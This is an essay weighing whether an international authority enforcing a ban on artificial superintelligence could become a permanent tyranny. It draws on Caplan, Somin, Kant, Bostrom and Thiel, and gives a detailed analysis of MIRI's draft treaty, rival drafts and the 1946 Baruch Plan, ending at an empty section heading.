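# Would a Global Authority That Bans Advanced AI Become a Lasting Tyranny?

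## The argument that a worldwide ban could end in permanent tyranny

A worldwide ban on advanced AI would be an international agreement to stop every country from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its supporters fear that ASI would escape human control and kill everyone. Some critics share part of that fear but are more afraid of the ban. They argue that an institution strong enough to stop AI research everywhere could become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow. People have long had this worry about world government, and most of the reasoning behind it is years older than current AI, with some of it centuries older.

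Totalitarianism is rule that tries to control every part of people's lives, including their beliefs, and not only to keep power. Stable totalitarianism is a totalitarian regime that lasts for many centuries or forever. A world government is a single authority with general coercive power over all states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as all humankind under one common political authority. A ban authority is narrower. It consists of the international body that would prevent the development of advanced AI and the states that would enforce its decisions. Much of the dispute is about whether a ban authority could grow into a world government.

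*Peter Thiel Meets the Antichrist* (Angus, 2026) quotes a one-sentence statement, signed by more than a hundred AI experts in 2023, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not ask for a ban. The argument for a global ban is roughly that if ASI would kill people everywhere, it is equally dangerous wherever it is built. A country that bans it alone stops only its own laboratories. Each government that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue too, and even if most countries signed a treaty, companies could move to one that hadn't. Supporters of a global ban therefore call for inspectors, sanctions against countries that refuse and, as a last resort, force.

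### How tyrannies ended, and what a world state would change

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the danger most fully in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan points out that they needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to remake human beings. He distinguishes totalitarianism from ordinary authoritarian rule, which has been common and durable throughout history.

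The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, but Caplan thinks this was mostly an accident and not in their nature. Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so a more cautious Hitler would probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Their systems then ran into the succession problem, the risk that a dictatorship splits or softens when its leader dies or is replaced. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect gave farming back to private hands, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet Union broke up. Caplan attributes these changes to new leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He thinks economic failure does not explain the timing, because communist rule was very secure while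 Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

Caplan attributes that unwillingness largely to subjects and officials comparing their country with freer or richer ones. News of the gap leaked in, and the people most likely to see it first-hand were near the top of the party. Contact with other countries therefore weakens the loyalty of a totalitarian government's future leaders. The government can avoid this only by isolating the country, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But an isolated country stops borrowing ideas, falls behind, and may become so weak that its neighbours can remove its rulers at little risk.

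A world government would not face that choice, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. No foreign army could invade, and there would be no richer neighbour to make officials doubt the regime. Caplan adds that stagnation might even help the regime, because a rule against all change is easier to apply than a rule against dangerous change.

The military half of the argument is close to a truism, because a state with no foreign rivals cannot lose a foreign war, though it can still lose a civil one. The half about comparison rests on an interpretation of what a few senior officials came to believe, and Caplan concedes that there are few cases and that the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one. His Econlib post on Orwell's *1984*, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, narrows this half, because in it he doubts that contact with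 foreigners would seriously endanger a totalitarian system and attributes the prohibition on such contact to paranoid leaders. Orwell's passage is about the average citizen and Caplan's chapter is mainly about elites, so Caplan's two views are compatible only if elites are the ones who matter.

Because of this emphasis on elites, Caplan worries less about better surveillance than about technologies that would prevent change at the top. After Stalin, he argues, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid, and the main threat to the system came from secret sceptics inside the party. He fears brain scans or genetic tests that would keep such people out of high office, and life extension, which would remove a dictator's need for a successor.

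The chapter's closest parallel to an AI ban is its environmental scenario. Caplan imagines governments tiring of signing a separate treaty for each problem and agreeing to a single broad one, then putting economic pressure on countries that hold out, and then creating a global environmental agency. Because environmental policy affects the whole economy, an agency with enough power to reach its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and could eventually become a political union. An AI ban fits this pattern imperfectly, because a ban on the most advanced systems affects fewer parts of life than emissions rules do, unless enforcing it also means controlling ordinary computers.

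Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for such a union. He also concedes that if humanity really is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil, which is the point supporters of a ban would press hardest. He put the chance of a thousand-year world tyranny arising in the next millennium at 5 per cent, then remarked in a post for Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

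The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book, objected in correspondence with Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present division into states does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that this offers little reassurance, because if it later became totalitarian, no free country would remain outside it. Bostrom had also suggested that one nation could use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest. Caplan found it highly implausible that the leading nation could keep its monopoly long enough to do so. If Bostrom is right, unrestricted AI development could also lead to world tyranny, and the risk of a ban should be weighed against that danger as well as against extinction.

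### Nowhere to go

Caplan writes mostly about what rulers learn from other countries, while the legal scholar Ilya Somin focuses on exit, the ability of people or states to leave a ruler's jurisdiction. Exit is impossible when there are no other countries. Because he values it, Somin supports free trade and a strong presumption for open borders, and opposes world government, in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that emigration is the one political choice an ordinary person can make decisively. A single vote almost never settles an election, so voters have little reason to inform themselves, while a family picking a country has to live with the result and so chooses carefully. Governments that might lose people and capital also have a reason to treat people well. Somin wrote in an earlier post for The Volokh Conspiracy that people under an oppressive world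 government would have no recourse except violent rebellion.

Somin argues that even a world government that started out democratic could become a dictatorship. He supposes that the chance of this happening is 1 per cent in any year, and says that this adds up to 37 per cent over a century. The correct figure is about 63 per cent, because multiplying 0.99 by itself a hundred times gives about 0.37, which is the chance that the government is still democratic at the end. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the danger never shrinks as institutions mature.

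An authority that banned only the building of ASI would leave people free to emigrate, and countries would still differ as much as before in their taxes, religion and press. Somin nevertheless extends the argument to such bodies. He says that the more powerful and centralised global institutions become, the more likely they are to turn into a world state in practice, and that fewer people will notice in time to object if it isn't called one. His evidence is mostly the growth of central power in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia. Those governments have a general remit, and an inspectorate that deals only with AI may not grow in the same way.

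He prefers agreements among a few major powers, and cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as proof that voluntary treaties can work. The big emitters of greenhouse gases can make most of the needed cuts even if small states cheat. But an agreement on ASI works only as long as no state outside it can build ASI.

### Kant's soulless despotism

Immanuel Kant argued in the First Supplement to *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a world of separate states, though a condition of war, was better than their fusion under one power, because "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent". He expected the single power to become a soulless despotism, which would stifle the seeds of the good and then fall into anarchy.

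Kant argued that a world government would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy, because law weakens as the territory it covers grows. People who quote him against world government usually rely on the despotism, but the collapse conflicts with the claim that such a tyranny would be permanent. Modern communications have made distance less of an obstacle, and several scholars attribute Kant's claim to his limited historical experience. Still, anyone who predicts an endless tyranny needs to explain why it would not decay. Caplan attempts this by pointing to loyalty tests and dictators who do not die.

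Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, argues that Kant seriously meant his warning about despotism to apply to any world state, however it came about. Its affairs would be too remote from people's lives to sustain public debate, and its ruler, facing no rivals, would not need to leave subjects the freedom on which commerce depends. This resembles Caplan's argument, but here rivalry matters because the ruler needs a strong economy, not because it makes his successors doubt the system. In *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), Pauline Kleingeld instead takes Kant to object only to a world state imposed by force. On this reading, the warning doesn't apply to a treaty that states join freely, though it may apply to one that threatens outsiders with sanctions or bombing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant kept a world republic as his ultimate ideal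 and settled for a federation of free states in the meantime.

### The case for strong global governance

None of these writers had to consider a technology that could end civilisation unless somebody stopped it everywhere. Bostrom considers that situation in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His leading example is an imagined history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among millions of people, some would use one, and cities would be destroyed.

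Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In the default condition, which describes today's world, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy everything if they could.

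Bostrom argues that stopping technology altogether is hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe, and that changing people's motives would offer at best partial protection. The remaining options are preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. If a biotechnology were deadly enough, he argues, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would put everyone else at unacceptable risk. He illustrates full policing with a camera and microphone worn around every person's neck and software that monitors the feed.

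ASI may not be that sort of technology. Bostrom lists AI among the possible sources of a different danger, in which powerful actors such as states face strong incentives to do something destructive. The remedy there is to bind governments and inspect what they do, and he thinks domestic surveillance helps much less. So how intrusive an AI ban would be depends on how many people could build ASI. Inspectors can visit data centres if building it takes an enormous one, but if some future method lets a small team do it on ordinary machines, enforcement starts to resemble making people wear the camera round their necks.

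Bostrom discusses all the dangers that Caplan and Somin describe. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a pernicious ideology or interest group took it over, political progress might stop for good. A surveillance system on standby is "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intends to activate it. He suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, but he doesn't claim that these safeguards would work. He also gives an argument against waiting, which is that a system built carefully in calm years might prevent a worse one from being built hastily in a panic.

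He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, and says only that it adds a reason for stronger governance, without judging the overall balance. That reason supports only the power to settle the very gravest problems, and does not require a body that makes states cooperate on everything else. But he allows that one dominant superpower imposing its will in an emergency would in theory be enough, and that arrangement would not ease worries about tyranny.

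### Fear as the route to power

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, reverses Bostrom's argument. He warns of the Antichrist, or in secular terms, a ruler or system that dominates the whole world. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he said that old novels about such a figure never explain how he wins. Thiel's explanation is that people submit out of fear. In his view, hardly anyone wants a global surveillance state for its own sake, but since 1945 people have been able to imagine the end of the world, and frightened people will accept a great deal from whoever promises safety. Stopping AI, he said, would mean having to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". He also compared a world state to an East Germany that nobody could escape, though he was talking about tax rates when people can't move away.

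He concluded that people should worry more about the world state than about catastrophe, because almost nobody worries about the world state. That does not follow. Neglect may be a reason to look harder at a danger, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is.

Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes Thiel as since accusing Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg of arguing for "world government to stop science". This is wrong about Bostrom, who rejects a general halt to technology and presents policing and governance as a way of making it safe to continue. A 2026 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe, described in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), makes a better point. It argues that even if such campaigners mean well, their treaties and moratoriums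 would build machinery that a later ruler could use. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that by that autumn Thiel was presenting AI regulation in general as a path to centralised control, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were backing a deliberate slowdown.

Lichtenberg replies that Thiel's villain looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies, and that the theory closes off debate, since nobody can discuss in good faith a rule that serves ultimate evil. The first reply questions Thiel's motive but doesn't refute his argument. The second is a stronger objection. If every regulation is a step towards world tyranny, the theory gives a government no way to distinguish a safety audit from a world police force, which it would need to do. Reason reports that the columnist Ross Douthat raised a different problem with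 Thiel, that such a ruler could use Palantir's own surveillance technology. The tools of control may therefore be developed whether or not there is a ban.

### Five links in the chain

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the problem somewhat below the most urgent ones because several unlikely steps would have to happen first. The path from a ban authority to stable totalitarianism has five steps.

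1. The authority gains coercive power. Inspectors who can only publish reports threaten nobody's liberty. The argument needs a body, or states acting for it, that can punish and use force.
2. Somebody captures it, or it expands. Capture is the taking over of an institution by a person, faction or state that uses its powers for other ends. Mandate expansion is the growth of its tasks or powers beyond those it began with, and this needs no villain, only officials with a plausible reason for the next step.
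3. Members cannot leave. A withdrawal clause, the treaty article that says how a state may lawfully leave, could break the chain here. But a ban that states can quit at will may not stop ASI, so its designers have a motive to make leaving hard.
4. It comes to rule generally. Control over laboratories and computer chips has to become control over speech, movement, property and belief.
5. Its rule lasts. The regime has to get through changes of leader, breakaway regions and the decay that Kant expected, for centuries.

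The tyranny arrives only if every link in the chain holds, so its probability is found by multiplying the probabilities of the links. If each link had a 50 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a probability of about 3 per cent. Those odds are only illustrative, and the links are hard to judge separately because they affect one another. For example, a faction that has captured the authority will try to stop members from leaving, and a superpower that runs the ban from the start doesn't need to capture it. The process could also stop partway. An authority that exceeded its mandate and bullied its members, but never ruled their citizens' lives, would be a bad institution but far from a permanent tyranny.

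## A published draft of the ban: its powers and its safeguards against abuse

Whether a ban authority could become a tyranny depends a good deal on what its founding text allows and on who can stop it. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft of such a text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft has fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, for an agreement led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues offer it as an illustration for negotiators to revise, and call its numbers their best guesses. They concede that the agreement opens some routes to authoritarian abuse, but think it opens fewer than the present race to build artificial superintelligence.

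### Powers over training, chips and research

Developers train an AI model through an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. More calculation generally produces a more capable model, so the draft sets its limits in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a training run. Nobody in a member country may train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission. Smaller runs are allowed without permission. For models that existed before the agreement, further training has a separate limit of 10²³ operations.

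The main ceiling is lower than the amount of computation developers were already using. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using those models, and officials could authorise larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

To get permission for a training run in the middle band, a developer must open all its code and data to officials and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must then be present at the site and approve the run in writing. A university in Brazil would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments to train a medium-sized model. Either side can refuse, and the draft does not limit the grounds for refusal or let the developer appeal.

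The rules on hardware measure computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a site that the authority knows about and monitors. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Countries would have 120 days to find and register clusters above the limit and to move the smaller ones into shared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors and cameras would watch the sites continuously, and the authority could require devices that let it switch chips off from a distance. Officials would have to approve every transfer of AI chips in advance, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy them.

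Restricted research includes work on better methods of training general-purpose AI, spreading training over many small sites, and improving the design or manufacture of AI chips. Officials would class each activity as controlled, meaning they monitor it, or prohibited. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to punish people who did it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

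To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and each researcher's own government could supervise. Officials could also monitor the employment of people who used to work on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, but that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The number of people interviewed would depend on how broadly officials defined a neighbouring field.

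Article XII lets a member state take what the draft calls Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that somebody is building ASI or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A state may take them even against a country that never joined. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first, but a state may skip them in an emergency, and it does not need anybody's permission to act.

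A definition in Article II broadens this power by requiring members to assume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build ASI. A company that secretly trained a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 would therefore meet the test for a Protective Action, even if it only wanted a better chatbot. The response would still have to be necessary and proportionate, and most governments would presumably try talking first. But the legal trigger is exceeding a numerical limit, which officials can lower.

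### Who would run it

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. MIRI describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China, though others could join later. The Council would set policy and the budget, approve surprise inspections and appoint a Director-General, who would run the Coalition Technical Body. That body would keep the register of chips and the list of approved techniques, and decide which research to restrict.

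Only Council members fund the regular budget, so the other countries could not restrain the authority by withholding money. The Technical Body must also pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both founders, the two governments with the strongest AI industries. Despite the draft's confidentiality rules, they would still receive what every other member had declared about its own AI industry.

The draft describes a ban authority rather than a world government, because the Technical Body has no troops, relies on national governments for most of its intelligence, and deals only with AI.

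### The safeguards

The draft contains these limits on abuse:

- All "proactive" Council decisions need consensus, and each Council member can veto decisions of the Technical Body.
- The Director-General serves for four years and can have one further term. The Council can recall the Director-General at any time.
- In urgent cases the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. Such changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them.
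- The authority can make at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. These are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The country under inspection and the country that asked for the visit must both approve the inspectors.
- Members must offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers who report violations, and to their families. Employers cannot use confidentiality contracts to silence them.
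- A state that takes a Protective Action must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, either at the start or as soon as security permits. The Council reviews every action afterwards.
- States may not use Protective Actions as a pretext for seizing territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims. The draft forbids permanent occupation and annexation.

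Some of these safeguards improve on those for nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspection rules do not protect informants from government retaliation. But the draft's limit on inspections is weaker than it sounds, because it does not cover continuous monitoring of registered sites and the Council can change it.

### What one founder could block

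Suppose the United States suspects that China has a secret data centre. Under Article XI it first asks China, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer is unconvincing, the United States can take the matter to the Council, whose only other member is China. None of the fifteen articles requires an accused member to stand aside. China could therefore block the inspection, a finding that it broke the agreement, and any penalty. The United States could do the same if China accused it.

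The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that a finding of guilt is not a "proactive" decision. However, MIRI describes the Council as working by unanimous consensus and mentions no exception for such findings.

If a veto blocked the Council, the accuser could still act alone, through means that include its own intelligence services, sanctions and, under Article XII, force. The veto keeps the Council from controlling either founder, but it also makes the Council least useful in the most dangerous disputes, when a shared inspection would be the best alternative to an attack. In those disputes, war between the founders is a greater danger than tyranny over everyone.

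If the United States bombed a data centre in a smaller country and said the site was being used to build ASI, the Council would review the attack, but the United States could veto any finding that it was unjustified. Members also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. That promise covers only actions that meet the draft's conditions, but no independent body decides whether an action met them.

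Powerful states already behave this way without an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Their draft would require an attacker to explain the attack and would forbid certain aims. But other states would also promise not to punish the attacker, which they do not do now. Whether smaller countries would be safer on balance depends on whether public statements restrain a superpower more than the fear of reprisals does.

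The veto is more useful against capture. A would-be dictator in Washington could not make the Council do anything that Beijing opposed, and vice versa. Anyone who wanted to use the Council for other ends would have to control or persuade both governments. Bostrom worried that a world government would be a single point of failure, and the rivalry between the founders gives this one some protection while it lasts.

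That protection doesn't cover the powers each founder holds separately. A captured American government could still refuse medium-sized training runs anywhere in the agreement's territory, receive every member's declarations, and carry out Protective Actions.

The rules on the Director-General have similar gaps. The Council decides on recall, so one founder could keep a Director-General whom the other wanted to remove, although the other could then veto the Technical Body's actions. No article stops a Director-General from reissuing the same emergency change on the thirty-first day. This gap matters less than it would in an organisation with a strong executive, because either founder could presumably use its veto to end the practice.

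### What both founders could do together

When the two founders agree, the other members have almost no say. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus on it. The Council must circulate the proposal with its reasons, and other countries can send suggestions, which the Council may ignore. Every three years it must invite all members to a review conference, but the conference cannot decide anything.

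Two governments could therefore rewrite the agreement for everybody. They could abolish the limit on inspections in other countries, drop the ban on regime change, or extend the agreement from AI to another technology. The draft treats changes to its purposes and system of government as ordinary subjects for amendment, so they could expand its mandate without breaking the rules. A country that objected would have to leave, and the withdrawal article makes that difficult.

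Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits, and it would probably provide that protection. But it would also let one founder keep a restriction in force long after the other founder and every other member wanted to lift it.

### No court and no outside audit

None of the articles creates a court or provides for an independent audit of the Council or the Technical Body. Only states can start a dispute. The commentary mentions that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages its members to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, but the draft has no equivalent clause.

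An individual has no remedy under the agreement either. A scientist can ask the Technical Body to clarify or move the boundary of restricted research, but the division that drew the boundary would answer the request. A developer whose training run the inspectors refused, or an owner who had to move a cluster, could only go to a court in their own country.

Countries would punish forbidden research under their own laws, which in some countries would give scientists substantial protection. An American scientist, for example, would presumably have an American trial. Scher and colleagues note that the US government might have to compensate people if it took their chips, and that American courts have never settled whether the government can keep privately produced research secret. In 1979 it tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but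 dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. In a country without independent courts, a scientist would have far less protection, and the draft does not supply what is missing.

The whistleblower article protects people who report violations of the agreement to the coalition or to a member government. A corrupt inspection or a dishonest Protective Action would also violate the agreement, so the article may cover people who report one, but all its examples concern hidden AI work, such as concealed chips and secret training. An official who discovered that both founders were abusing their powers and told a newspaper could not count on its protection.

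These omissions would be fairly easy to fix in the text. Negotiators could make an accused member abstain, let a panel of judges hear complaints from individuals, and require a share of the other members to consent to amendments. The abstention rule would be hard to get accepted, because the veto is a large part of what makes the agreement tolerable to Washington and Beijing. The same objection does not seem to apply to an outside audit of the Technical Body's finances or its handling of secrets.

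### Why the limits would have to keep falling

The authority's mandate would have to expand somewhat over time, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling threefold each year. A fixed limit on hardware therefore permits more capable models every year. To keep the same level of capability out of reach, the authority would have to cut the limit to a third annually.

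The limit would fall from 16 H100s to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two, and about 0.6 after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers. On those figures, the limit would reach an ordinary home computer after roughly three and a half to four and a half years, by which time inspectors would have moved from data centres into people's houses.

The authors do not want this. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say trying would be morally undesirable. Their timetable for registering hardware marks single chips as "Never". Avoiding such monitoring is the main reason for the ban on research, because the limit can stay where it is if nobody discovers better methods. The authors also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required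 computing by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another discovery of that size would reduce a safe limit from 16 chips to about two, perhaps with little warning.

The threefold rate comes from years when a large, well-funded industry was looking for improvements, and a research ban would lower it. But a lower rate may still be too fast, because the authors expect that the ban might have to last for decades. If secret work and lucky discoveries still reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.2 each year, the limit would fall from 16 chips to one in about fifteen years. The authors set their thresholds below the level they considered dangerous, which gives some room for error, though nobody knows how much.

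The research ban spares the owners of ordinary computers from intrusion, but governments would instead have to watch what some scientists study, teach and publish. Those scientists are a much smaller group, at least at first. The authors expect the ban's boundary to move. Their commentary says officials may later need to restrict research on consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, or on other approaches to AI, including brain-inspired ones. The Technical Body could make these changes without a formal amendment, as long as neither founder used its veto.

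How intrusive a ban must be also depends on when it starts. The draft mainly controls training because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of doing much to advance ASI themselves. They argue that once models can do AI research, an authority must also control how people use them, which takes more invasive measures. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a ban adopted in 2027 would probably need more power over the everyday use of AI than this draft provides.

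### How other proposals divide the power

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a different version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This draft has the same limits on training and chips and much of the same wording, but it spreads authority over many more states. Every member has a vote in an annual conference, which sets policy and controls the budget. Five of the council's fifteen seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference fills the other ten by election.

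This council decides most things by majority, so an accused superpower could not block an inspection or a finding of guilt by itself. A majority could also condemn a Protective Action over the attacker's objection, but a single state could still attack before explaining why. Amendments are much harder to pass than in the MIRI agreement, because any member can veto them.

Developers also get somewhat better treatment. If the agency doesn't answer within 30 days when a developer asks to train a medium-sized model, the developer can go ahead. The agency can extend the deadline, but governments can appeal against excessive delay. The agency must keep the details of a declared training run to itself unless it concludes that the run breaks the treaty. This version is harsher in one respect, since it would let officials monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment.

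Majority voting has its own dangers. Eight of the fifteen council members could tighten the limits on training and research against the wishes of the other seven, and the agency would have its own inspectors to enforce the new limits. The commentary on the If Anyone Builds It draft acknowledges that more centralisation requires more trust, and that states may doubt whether the agency would be independent of its strongest members. People who mainly fear domination by two superpowers should prefer this draft, while those who fear an international body that acts independently of its members may prefer the MIRI agreement, in which the founders can block almost anything.

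The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes regulating AI in tiers and prohibiting only the kinds that pose an extreme risk to humanity, until developers can make them safe. It suggests separate bodies for political decisions, scientific advice and monitoring, along with a mechanism for adjudicating disputes. Of these, the MIRI agreement most obviously lacks the adjudication mechanism. Such a mechanism would help most if it could hear cases against the council's leading members, including cases brought by individuals.

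*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would first prevent anyone from building ASI for 20 years and then create international institutions, with the goal of an oversight system "that does not collapse over time". Its supporters consider durability essential because a ban that fell apart in a geopolitical crisis could be followed by a race to build ASI. A critic such as Caplan would ask what could remove the same system if bad people took charge of it.

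Advocates have also proposed far weaker and far stronger designs. In the weakest, states agree to a cap on computing power, enforce it themselves, report their own large stocks of chips and leave the creation of an agency to later talks. Without an agency, this design would create little power for anyone to seize, but it would also do little to stop governments from cheating.

The most elaborate proposal would concentrate most of the world's advanced computing in a few sites under an international organisation. A minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could together shut the sites down with remote off-switches. If someone captured the organisation, strong states could destroy the sites with missiles. This plan does more to address capture than the MIRI agreement does, since it allows for the possibility that the central body may abuse its power and gives outsiders a remedy. But it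 also puts far more power in one place, and only countries with missiles could use the final safeguard.

### Where governments stand

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about artificial superintelligence (ASI) to agree to a halt. Neither country had adopted such a ban by late 2026. ControlAI's founder was still urging the United States in a June 2026 Persuasion essay to prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement. The founder warned that within a few years the computing needed to build superintelligence could shrink so much that monitoring would become impossible.

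Support has grown among individual politicians. ControlAI (2026) counts more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, and says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. ControlAI campaigns for a ban, and the lawmakers it briefed did not necessarily endorse one. Those who agree that ASI is dangerous may still reject foreign inspectors or air strikes on data centres.

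MIRI imagines governments adopting its agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then exchange information and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits that other countries could also accept. This gradual approach would let governments test each safeguard before adding the next power. It also resembles Caplan's account of how a political union could grow out of environmental treaties, except that MIRI has announced the later stages in advance.

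## The nuclear non-proliferation regime: a coercive prohibition that did not become a tyranny

Governments have debated handing a dangerous technology to a world authority once before. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, American officials proposed an agency with more direct power than any body in the MIRI agreement. The Soviet Union refused, and governments later settled for a weaker system, which has lasted more than half a century. That system is the closest precedent for an AI ban because most states have promised never to build nuclear weapons, foreign inspectors check on them, and a state that cheats risks sanctions or worse.

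### The Baruch Plan

The proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the US undersecretary of state, and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan for Atomic Weapons* quotes their view that there was "no prospect for security" in agreements that merely outlawed the weapons and relied on policing. A country that ran its own uranium plants could quickly switch them to making bombs, and inspectors would have to guess at its intentions. The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to take over the dangerous work. According to the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the authority would have been the sole owner of the technology and promoted its peaceful uses. Any nationally run uranium plant would then have been a violation, whatever its purpose.

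The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of that speech, he said the choice was between world peace and world destruction. He kept the idea of ownership and added penalties. A telegram from Evatt, Australia's external affairs minister, reproduces Baruch's demand for "immediate, swift and sure punishment" of violators, including Nuremberg-style trials of individuals. The permanent members of the Security Council could not have used their vetoes to protect a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working.

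Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected the Baruch Plan in July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) recounts that the authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control, and that the United States could count on a majority. Moscow saw a body dominated by America's friends that would own mines and laboratories on Soviet soil and decide whom to punish, while America kept its bombs for the time being. Gromyko had already proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, as Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington. That proposal would have required the United States to disarm before anyone had tested the controls.

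Fear of capture was probably not the only Soviet motive, so better voting rules might not have secured agreement. The Soviet Union had its own bomb project and tested its first weapon in 1949. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* describes Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, as following the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

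Still, the strongest body that governments have seriously considered for controlling a weapon was never created, because the Soviet Union would not submit to an institution it could not block. The MIRI agreement would give its two founders, Washington and Beijing, the veto that Gromyko wanted for Moscow. The If Anyone Builds It draft, with its majority votes, is closer to Baruch's design and would probably meet the same resistance.

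### The system that governments accepted

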